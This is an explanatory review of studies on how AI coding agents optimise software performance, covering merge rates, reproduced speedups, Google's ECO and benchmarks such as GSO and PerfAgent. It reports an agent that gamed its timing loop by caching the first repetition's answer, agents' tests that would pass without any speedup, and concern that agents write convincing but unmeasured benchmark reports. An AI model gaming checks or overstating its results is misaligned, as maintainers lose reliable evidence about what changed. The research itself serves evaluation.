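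This pilot study's sample was lopsided, because the agents' requests came from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) and the people's from projects with at least 500. The data ended in August 2025, so the agents are now well over a year old. To fix these problems, the same group collected 1,130 requests each from agents and people, all from one set of projects and submitted between December 2024 and June 2026. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

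| | Pilot, agents | Pilot, people | Follow-up, agents | Follow-up, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share merged | 57% | 65% | 54.4% | 73.3% |
| Median time to merge | 2 minutes | 2.7 hours | 5 hours | 19 hours |
| Reported a check of performance | 45.7% | 63.6% | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| Main evidence was a benchmark | 25% | 49% | 46.1% | 57.2% |
| Main evidence was reasoning from the code | 67.2% | 44.9% | 51.4% | 39.3% |

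The last two rows cover only pull requests that reported a check. The gap in benchmarking closed during the follow-up. In the second quarter of 2025, 31.6% of the agents' checks were benchmarks, against 49.4% of people's. A year later the figures were 60.1% and 58.7%. Peng and colleagues warn that agents may have learned to write convincing benchmark reports without measuring any better, and we can't tell whether they have from the text of a pull request.

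People's evidence was not strong either. In both groups, about half of the requests that reported a check gave no performance figure. Caching and buffering usually use more memory to gain speed, but fewer than one in five of the requests that reported a faster cache or buffer also reported higher memory use.

The category mix stayed almost the same. Memory changes, which include caching in this catalogue, made up 33.2% of agents' pull requests and 33.3% of people's, and algorithm changes made up 21.2% and 20.8%. With the larger sample, the overall difference became statistically significant (p = 0.040), but no category differed by more than 3.2 percentage points. A similar mix doesn't show equal skill, since an agent and an engineer can both add a cache even if only one of them adds it where the program spends its time.

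Researchers in 2026 also sorted 1,254 code changes from 216 agent pull requests by syntactic form. The most common forms were changing a name (37.0%), creating an object (26.4%) and changing a type (22.7%). Tools that speed up programs by trying many small edits could use these figures to try the most common forms first. But the form of an edit doesn't show whether it made the code faster. A new object might be a useful cache or a wasteful allocation, and a changed name might send a call to a faster function or just tidy the code.

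### Why maintainers merge fewer of agents' changes

Merge rates depend heavily on who is allowed to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 performance fixes that six agents proposed up to October 2025. Projects merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on. The rate was 73% for Codex and Claude Code, 50% for GitHub's Copilot and 30% for Cognition's Devin.

Codex and Claude Code submit pull requests from the account of the person running them, who usually merges them too. Copilot and Devin submit from a bot account, so someone else has to accept the work. People who merge their own agent's pull requests often do so within minutes and with no recorded review, which probably explains the two-minute median merge time in the pilot. One owner merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was meant to store a spectrogram's data for reuse, but it never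 set the field that marks the data as current, so the program kept recomputing the data.

People often merge their own pull requests, which raises their merge rate. Qi and colleagues looked at five projects that received many requests from both agents and people in early 2025. The projects merged 41% of agents' requests and 80% of people's. When someone other than the author had approved a request, the rates were 95% and 96%. Without such approval, projects still merged 61% of people's requests, mostly because the authors merged their own, but only 12% of agents'. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

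A case from CrewAI, a framework for building agents, shows how little a change's content can matter to whether it gets merged. The coding agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in a prompt. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

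Qi and colleagues found that the share of earlier agent pull requests a project had merged predicted whether it would accept a performance fix better than anything they measured about the fix. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, and those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) had reported that acceptance varied with the type of optimisation and was lowest for user interfaces. Qi and colleagues, who classified the fixes by hand, found no overall link between the type of change and its acceptance. The exception was changes that postpone work, of which projects merged only 40%.

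Maintainers gave no reason for 61% of rejections and asked for a measurement in only 3%.

### Do the claimed speedups hold up?

Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected fixes that had a reported measurement. They counted a claim as reproduced if the fix delivered at least half of the promised improvement, so a claim of 2× needed 1.5×. Six fixes met that threshold, four were faster but fell short, and 13 failed. The median speedup was 1.02×. One fix was supposed to make a function 2–7× faster but made it take two and a half times as long on 1,000 inputs. For 16 of the 23, though, the agent rerunning the fix had to write its own workload, which may not always have resembled the case the fix was meant for.

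Thirty merged fixes were also tested more thoroughly, at three input sizes with 12 runs each. Eighteen delivered a real gain and met any figure claimed for them. Three were faster but fell short of the claimed figure, and nine showed no significant gain or were slower. These results look better than those for the rejected fixes, but the samples and tests differed too much to show that maintainers pick the better patches.

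Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes also changed what the program does on inputs their tests didn't cover. One replaced a linear search in a Java library with a binary search. The binary search was 9% slower on the four keys in the fix's test and 4.8× faster on 600 keys, but it could miss a key if the program had added keys in descending order. The project later fixed this bug.

The tests that came with the merged fixes rarely checked the improvement. Of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so those tests would still pass if the speedup disappeared. An agent may also set a time limit too loose to be useful. Copilot gave one function a limit of 100 milliseconds, which the old version would have met because it took about 0.04 milliseconds.

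These agents date from 2025, and Qi and colleagues chose merged fixes that were easy to run in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains are easily lost. The share of fixes that improve performance may well be higher for current agents.

### Why a project may refuse a faster patch

A patch can speed up the code it changes without saving users any time. Copilot cut the loading time of a module in Thoth, a monitoring tool, from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some slow imports until the first initialisation command. The maintainer rejected the change because every session runs that command, so users would wait just as long.

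Maintainers also have to look after the code for years. A cache needs a rule for discarding old answers and a limit on its size, and anyone who later changes the underlying data has to know that the cache exists. Two fixes that both add caching show how much the design matters:

- In GitButler, a program for managing code changes, each branch on the screen looked up the user's name and email separately. Copilot wrote a new caching service that touched five files, with 175 lines added and 13 deleted. The maintainer closed the request within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had caching built in.
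- In assistant-ui, a library for chat interfaces, Devin wrapped five existing calls in the caching function that the project's framework provides. It deleted 45 of the 101 lines it changed, and the project merged it after 19 minutes.

The same difference appears across the whole collection, where deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the typical merged fix and 15% in the typical rejected one. In 50 of the 74 projects with both merged and rejected agents' fixes, the merged ones had a larger share of deletions. Qi and colleagues also gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair from the same agent and project, without saying which fix had been merged. It preferred the merged fix in 33 pairs and judged that the rejected fix added more machinery in 25. This is weaker evidence than the line counts because the model may have seen some of these public pull requests in training.

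Agents' fixes also tend to spread further through a project than human ones. Qi and colleagues found that 46% of agents' fixes changed several files to install one mechanism, whereas an earlier study of 570 human fixes found 27%. Part of this gap may be because the two studies covered different projects. In the follow-up by Peng and colleagues, the median agent pull request changed 130.5 lines and the median human one 81, but both touched three files.

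| Type of change across several files | Median lines changed | Median share of lines deleted | Adds a new file |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new shared component, such as a cache | 258 | 10% | 63% |
| The same small edit repeated in several places | 92 | 40% | 16% |

Projects that develop programming languages, data systems or build tools merged 37% of agents' wide-ranging fixes and 56% of their local ones. Content, library and server projects merged both kinds at about the same rate, so a shared component isn't always the wrong design.

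Experts often avoid the problem by changing the calculation. In the matplotlib example, the engineer simplified the arithmetic, which left less code to maintain, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet stored an angle that later developers must also keep correct.

### How Google's ECO finds and checks its edits

Much of the computing time in Google's data centres goes to programs that are individually too small to justify an engineer's attention. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *ECO*, describe a system that uses a language model to make small improvements to this code, which is written in C++. It works in five steps:

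1. Engineers search Google's code history for past speed improvements, about 55,000 in all, and group the mistakes they corrected. Examples are copying an object unnecessarily, looking up the same key twice, and growing a list without first reserving enough memory for it.
2. A profiler samples the programs running across Google's data centres. ECO assigns the time spent in shared libraries to the application code that called them, which leaves more than 10 million costly functions. It then searches these for code that resembles the known mistakes.
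3. The model rewrites the code. Automated tests run on everything the edit affects, and the model checks its own work against a list of common errors.
4. The engineers responsible for the code accept or reject the edit.
5. After release, the profiler tracks the new version's use of resources, and other tools undo changes that make things worse.

ECO's team has made more than 6,400 changes this way, covering over 25,000 lines, or about four lines per change. Google undid fewer than 0.5% of them. That figure counts only problems that someone noticed, but the profiler runs continuously, so a serious slowdown would be hard to miss. Lin and colleagues put the savings at several hundred thousand "normalised" cores, a unit that adjusts for processor speed. They estimate that the model costs about $3,000 per 10,000 changes, far less than the savings are worth.

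The model made many more edits than Google accepted. The table shows what happened to three types.

| | Unneeded copies | Repeated lookups | Unreserved memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Approved without further discussion | 40% | 5% | 41% |
| Approved after discussion | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Failed automated checks | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Reviewer said no | 36% | 47% | 23% |

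Repeated lookups did worst because of a subtle C++ rule that reading a missing key creates it with the value 0. Suppose a program should store 7 under a key that doesn't exist yet, or keep the smaller of 7 and the current value if it does. A shorter version that always stores the smaller of the two will store 0 instead of 7 when the key is missing.

ECO's typical edit sped up code less than an expert's did. Lin and colleagues had an expert optimise three small test programs by hand, with speedups of 3.59×, 1.22× and 1.82×. With the best prompting method, the model's typical speedups were 1.01×, 1.06× and 1.22×, although one attempt at the first program reached 5.90×, beating the expert's result. The model was Gemini Pro 1.0, an early one that Google has since replaced in ECO. Lin and colleagues argue that ECO doesn't need to beat experts because it can cover far more code than they can.

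### What human reviewers check

At Google, the code's owners decide whether an edit is correct and helpful, and whether they want the code changed at all. Some owners rejected ECO's edits because of their style.

Together AI, a company that runs open AI models for customers, also requires an engineer to approve every change its Together Compiler makes before customers' requests run on it, according to *GPU Kernel Optimization Gets 3.7x Boost via Together AI* (Cross, 2026). The compiler, launched in November 2026, uses agents to rewrite and combine the GPU kernels that a model uses, and an error in a kernel can take down a whole service. The company requires this approval even though its results suggest that the agents are already ahead of its own specialists on at least one model. In *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them*, Together AI reports that the compiler's kernels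 produced 2,118 tokens (words or parts of words) a second with a small Llama model on NVIDIA's B200 chip, 28% more than its hand-written kernels. Cross notes that the company has not published how its engineers carry out the review.

Reviewers make mistakes as well. A Google reviewer rejected an ECO edit that reserved space for two items because it looked wrong, although a later line in the same code required exactly two. Another reviewer received a correct edit that removed a repeated lookup, but asked for a different C++ function instead. After the team made that change, processor use rose sharply and Google had to undo the change.

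## Why do agents fall short of the expert, and what narrows the gap?

Agents now fall short mainly because they stop after finding part of the available gain. Older models often broke the program or made it slower. The table shows the outcomes of each model's patches on SWE-fficiency, using results from Ma and colleagues.

| Outcome | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
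| Fails the tests | 40% | 9% | 11% |
| Correct, but slower than the original code | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Faster than the original, but slower than the expert's code | 34% | 47% | 34% |
| Faster than the expert's code | 8% | 43% | 52% |

Partial speedups make up about a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures to beat the expert, but more than four fifths of Opus 4.5's. An agent might stop at a partial speedup because it worked on the wrong part of the code, gave up too soon, preferred a shallow fix, or couldn't write the code for a deeper one. One failed run can fit all four explanations, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one thing at a time.

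### Looking in the wrong place

Ma and colleagues profiled each workload before and after the expert's patch, and before and after the agent's, to measure how much time each patch saved in each function. They tested five pairings of a 2025 model with a harness, and in all five, over 68% of the expert's gain came from functions that the agent never edited. Between 37% and 48% of the expert's gain came from files where the agent had improved nothing, and another 27% to 33% came from functions the agent had not improved in files where it had improved something else.

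The 68% probably overstates the problem because the formula can count the expert's gain in nested functions more than once. Suppose function A calls function B in the same file, and the expert saves one second inside B. A profiler shows both functions running one second faster, since A's total time includes B's. The formula adds these up to two seconds of expert gain, but credits the agent only for the innermost function it improved. An agent that submitted the expert's exact patch would therefore get 50%. The wrong-file figure doesn't have this flaw, so it is safer to quote. However, it still gives no credit to an agent that reaches the same speedup by another route, such as by calling the expert's function less often from a different file.

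The agents also tended to improve code closer to the workload script. Their improvements were on average about four function calls below it, and the experts' were between four and a half and five.

Sometimes an agent finds the slow function but misunderstands why it is slow. On one GSO task, Shetty and colleagues saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to speed up a NumPy substring-counting function by running it in parallel. Python normally lets only one thread at a time run Python code, and starting extra processes takes time, so the new version was slower. After several failures the model recommended keeping the original, concluding that NumPy's string functions were already well optimised, although the expert's patch shows that they weren't.

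Knowing where to look isn't enough, however. On ISO-Bench, agents often edited the right part of the code and still trailed the engineer.

### Stopping early

Agents that trailed the expert on SWE-fficiency typically stopped after 30 to 50 of their 100 allowed actions. Ma and colleagues call this satisficing, or accepting the first measurable speedup instead of looking for a larger one. Agents also stopped early on GSO, where 75% of runs ended before step 100 even when Shetty and colleagues allowed 200 or more.

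Run length alone doesn't prove that agents fall short because they stop too early. The shortest runs on SWE-fficiency were the ones that beat the expert, presumably because an obvious fix takes few steps to find. An agent that stops after 40 actions, still behind the expert, may have given up on a solvable problem or run out of ideas.

A better test is to make the agent continue. Deng and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1. When the model signalled that it had finished, they timed its patch and asked it to improve the result, for up to five rounds. With only the new running time as feedback, GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 29.4% of GSO's tasks. The same model reached 19.6% in OpenHands, which stops when the model signals that it has finished. Part of the difference may come from the harness, since the repeated rounds ran in Mini-SWE-Agent.

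### A shallow fix, line by line

In the pandas task where the expert reached a 20.5× speedup and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 2.3×, both changed the same function, which compares a column with a value and returns true or false for each row. The column is stored in Arrow, a compact format with its own fast compiled routines, and some rows may have no value.

NumPy's true-or-false arrays can't mark missing values. If Arrow's result contained any, the original function's conversion to NumPy turned every entry into a Python object, which takes more memory and much longer to process. Pandas then went through these objects to build its final answer, an array of true-or-false values and a second array, the mask, that marks the missing ones.

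| | Expert | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| No missing values | Converts the result directly and adds an empty mask | Does the same |
| Some missing values | Replaces each missing value with "false" inside Arrow, then converts, and gets the mask from Arrow | Converts to Python objects, turns those into true or false, and gets the mask from Arrow |

Claude added a fast path that the program takes only when no values are missing. It also improved the other route by getting the mask from Arrow, as the expert did, but it kept the conversion to Python objects. The expert avoided that conversion with one extra call, which fills in missing values before the data leaves Arrow. The two versions are nearly identical when no values are missing, so the workload almost certainly had some.

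The expert's version takes about 5% of the original running time and Claude's takes about 43%. The conversion that Claude kept therefore accounts for most of its version's running time, nearly 40% of the original. Claude had found the right function, and profiling its own patch would have shown where the remaining time went.

Ma and colleagues saw this preference across many tasks. Agents tended to add caches, early exits and checks for special cases, while experts reduced the work done for every element, often by moving a loop into compiled code. On GSO, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes went further and replaced a library function by adding code to the file that runs when the package loads. One such patch sped up date formatting in pandas, but only for monthly dates in the default format.

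Agents' patches are also small. In more than 60% of the failed GSO runs, the agent edited at most 15% as many lines as the expert. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents avoid large changes, because on SWE-fficiency their results barely depended on the length of the expert's patch. They did worse when the workload ran for a long time or the expert's speedup was large. In the pandas task the expert changed only about eight lines, so a shallow fix isn't always shorter than the expert's.

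### Giving the agent the expert's plan

Shetty and colleagues tested whether agents would succeed if they knew what to do. They showed o4-mini each expert patch and had it write plans of up to ten points that listed the files to change and the idea behind each change. The agent then attempted the tasks with a plan but not the patch.

The plans were detailed. One, for NumPy's vector dot product, described replacing a Python function with a compiled C routine that calls a fast linear-algebra library. It listed the files to edit, the number types to support and what to do when the library wasn't available. With such plans, o4-mini matched the expert on only 5.7% of tasks in one attempt. No model in the original test had reached 5% without a plan.

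A plan removes most of the difficulty of finding the bottleneck and choosing a method, so this result suggests that o4-mini couldn't carry out the work. It was particularly weak at this, since it often avoided C and C++ altogether. But it also tended to stop early, which a plan doesn't prevent. An agent that completes three of a plan's ten points and submits a small speedup will fail even if it could have written the other seven.

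### The 66 tasks where no agent matched the expert

The audit by Chen and colleagues is another test of whether agents choose the wrong kind of optimisation. For each of the 66 tasks on which none of the ten pooled systems matched the expert, they took the systems' fastest correct patch and had GPT-5.5 assign it and the expert's patch each to a broad category from the SysLLMatic catalogue.

| Category of the expert's patch | Tasks | Best agent patch in the same category |
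|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 31 | 21 |
| Code structure | 16 | 7 |
| Memory | 12 | 3 |
| Build settings | 3 | 0 |
| Control flow | 3 | 1 |
| Data structure | 1 | 0 |
| All | 66 | 32 |

In 32 tasks, the agent chose the expert's category but its patch was still slower. Those patches reached a median of 89.8% of the expert's speedup, compared with 81.1% for patches that used a different category, so choosing the expert's category goes with a smaller gap but doesn't close it. Four of the 32 same-category patches were below 50% of the expert's speedup, while 11 of the patches in another category reached at least 90%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is mostly due to implementation depth, meaning that agents often have a useful idea but don't apply it widely or carefully enough. The pandas patch fits this description well, although it comes from an older model.

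These groups are small. With 3 matches out of 12 memory tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Relabelling two or three patches would noticeably change the rates, and some relabelling is likely because labellers often disagree about such categories. The low rate for memory isn't firm evidence of a weakness, but it is worth testing on more tasks.

The comparison also leaves out the 384 tasks on which at least one system matched the expert. If the patches that matched the expert nearly always used the expert's category, choosing the right category would matter more than it appears to from these 66 tasks. Labelling the 384 tasks in the same way would show whether they did.

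### Instructions and readable measurements

Several experiments have tried to narrow the gap by giving agents better ways to measure performance. *PerfBench* (Garg, Moghaddam and Sundaresan, 2025) contains 81 performance bugs from 32 projects written for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. The agent gets the code and the original bug report, which may describe a program that hangs or crashes from lack of memory. A fix succeeds if it improves at least one benchmark, makes none worse and passes the project's existing tests, which is an easier standard than matching the expert.

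Garg and colleagues compared the standard OpenHands agent with a version that had two changes. Its instructions included writing a benchmark before editing the code and running it again afterwards. A small program also cut the benchmark's output down to its summary table, because a single run could print more than 10,000 tokens and crowd out other information the model needed.

| Type of bug | Tasks | Standard agent | Modified agent |
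|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 33 | 2 | 6 |
| Threads and concurrency | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Algorithms and data structures | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Input/output and serialisation (converting data for storage or sending) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Build and test tools | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 81 | 3 (3.7%) | 16 (19.7%) |

These figures are for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 improved from 1.2% to 14.8%. The modified Claude agent also cost less per task ($5.03 instead of $7.92) and took fewer steps.

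The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because the scoring depends on benchmarks that the agent writes itself in one .NET framework. The modified agent was told to write these benchmarks, but the standard agent was told only to write a script that reproduced the error, so a correct fix could fail because there was no benchmark to measure it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that poor benchmarks can make good fixes fail. They also made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show which one helped.

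### What each part of PerfAgent adds

The PerfAgent study by Deng and colleagues has better controls. PerfAgent runs a profiler on the workload for ten seconds, discards the time spent on setup, and lists the hotspots with their self-time and total time. A separate call to the language model summarises this list. After each submission, the harness rebuilds the project and runs only the tests that the changed code affects. If they pass, it profiles the new version and gives the agent a new summary for another attempt. At the end, it keeps the fastest correct patch, which may not be the last.

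The table gives the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 reached at least 95% of the expert's speed, after shortcuts were removed. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks.

| Agent | GSO (102 tasks) | SWE-fficiency-Lite (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Codex | 17.7% | 39% |
| Written instructions for using the profiler | 16.7% | 44% |
| Repeated rounds, with running times only | 29.4% | 46% |
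| Repeated rounds, with tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Repeated rounds, with profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| Repeated rounds, with tests and profiles (PerfAgent) | 39.2% | 74% |

Telling the agent how to use a profiler did not help it on GSO, but giving it a short profile summary after every round did, with or without test feedback. When the agent already had test feedback, adding profile summaries raised its score from 20.6% to 39.2% on GSO and from 46% to 74% on SWE-fficiency-Lite.

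Adding tests without profiles seems to have hurt the agent's results on GSO. Its patches were correct more often, but fewer of them made the program noticeably faster. The agent may have become more cautious or spent more of its $5-per-task budget on repairing failures. But Deng and colleagues ran each version only once, so the drop of nine tasks could be partly luck.

The gap between PerfAgent and OpenHands is too large for that. PerfAgent matched the expert on 27 GSO tasks where OpenHands didn't, and OpenHands did so on seven where PerfAgent didn't. On SWE-fficiency-Lite the counts were 52 and four. In three of PerfAgent's seven losses on GSO, its patch did well on the visible script but less well on the hidden tests.

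The loop can also reward shortcuts. In an early version of the running-times-only test, the reported time was an average over many repetitions of the workload. The agent learned to store the answer from the first repetition and return it for the rest. Of its 62 apparent successes on SWE-fficiency-Lite, 18 used this or a similar shortcut. When the researchers timed only the first repetition, the number of shortcuts fell to three.

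### More attempts or more rounds?

PerfAgent uses more computing time than a single run, so its gains could come from the extra time rather than better feedback. To check this, Deng and colleagues ran OpenHands five times on each task and picked the best patch using the benchmark's hidden tests, which no real user would have.

| | GSO | Cost per task | SWE-fficiency-Lite | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
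| Best of five OpenHands runs | 26.5% | $11.01 | 68% | $9.91 |
| PerfAgent | 39.2% | $2.88 | 74% | $4.25 |

Five fresh attempts did nearly as well as the guided loop on SWE-fficiency-Lite but not on GSO, probably because the two benchmarks need different kinds of change. The typical expert patch in SWE-fficiency-Lite edits 20 lines, and 88% of the patches are entirely in Python, so another attempt has a fair chance of finding the right idea. GSO's patches are about seven times as long, and most include lower-level code, which an agent is less likely to get right by starting again.

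In earlier experiments on GSO, eight separate runs of 50 steps beat one run of 400. But most runs stop before step 100 whatever their limit, so the single long run probably used only a fraction of its 400 steps. The result shows that a higher limit doesn't help an agent that stops by itself, but leaves open whether working longer on one attempt would help. Extra attempts also had diminishing returns, with little improvement after the eighth.

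Later rounds improved the patches when the harness made the agent continue. On GSO, the average speedup of PerfAgent's patches rose from 2.5× after the first round to 6.4× after the fifth. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, many runs used up their $5 budget before the third round. With double the budget, more of them continued, and the share of tasks on which the agent matched the expert rose from 74% to 77%, a change too small to distinguish from luck.

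Finding the hotspot is most useful to a model that can already write the fix, and a weaker model got much less from the same feedback. With the open-weight model Kimi K2, PerfAgent improved on OpenHands by ten percentage points on SWE-fficiency-Lite and by two tasks on GSO. With GPT-5.1, the improvement on SWE-fficiency-Lite was 48 points. According to Deng and colleagues, open-weight models struggled to pick out what mattered in the profile and to write the changes it pointed to.

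### Which explanations still hold for newer models

Results from newer models weaken the implementation explanation more than the others. With one attempt and no plan, o4-mini solved about 2% of GSO's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44.1%. Newer models also break far fewer tests. The expert-plan experiment therefore shows a limit of 2025 models, and a current model given the same plans would probably score far higher than 5.7%. Implementation skill still matters on the hardest tasks. On the 66 unmatched tasks, half of the best patches used the same kind of optimisation as the expert but were slower.

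Better feedback can help an agent as much as a better model. Before shortcuts were removed, GPT-5.1 in PerfAgent solved 45 of GSO's tasks, the same number as the newer Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands.

The localisation figures are harder to update, because Ma and colleagues calculated them only for models from 2025 and only for patches that were correct and gave some speedup. GSO reports that newer models explore more widely, which should help them find the right function. But profile summaries still helped GPT-5.1 a great deal, so finding the bottleneck was a problem for at least one strong model in late 2025.

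Stopping too early has lasted longer than the agents' other problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.3 Flash both still did it on some tasks. It is also the easiest problem to fix, because a harness can tell the agent to keep working.

The experiments can't fully separate these causes. A fresh profile after each round helps the agent find slow code, but it also shows that the program could still run faster, which is a reason to continue. PerfAgent's gains so far support both the localisation and the stopping explanations. In the expert-plan experiment, o4-mini may have failed because it lacked the skill or because it stopped partway through the plan.

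A clearer test would give a current model the same tasks and budget but vary the hint. Some runs would get the name of the function the expert changed, others only the size of the expert's speedup, and others the full plan. If the size of the speedup alone closed most of the gap, the main problem would be that agents don't know how much improvement is possible. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Anthropic's hiring problem after Hume hinted at the achievable score, which suggests this. For GPU kernels, an engineer can calculate a target from the chip's specifications, but most software has no such figure, so the agent has to judge when to stop.
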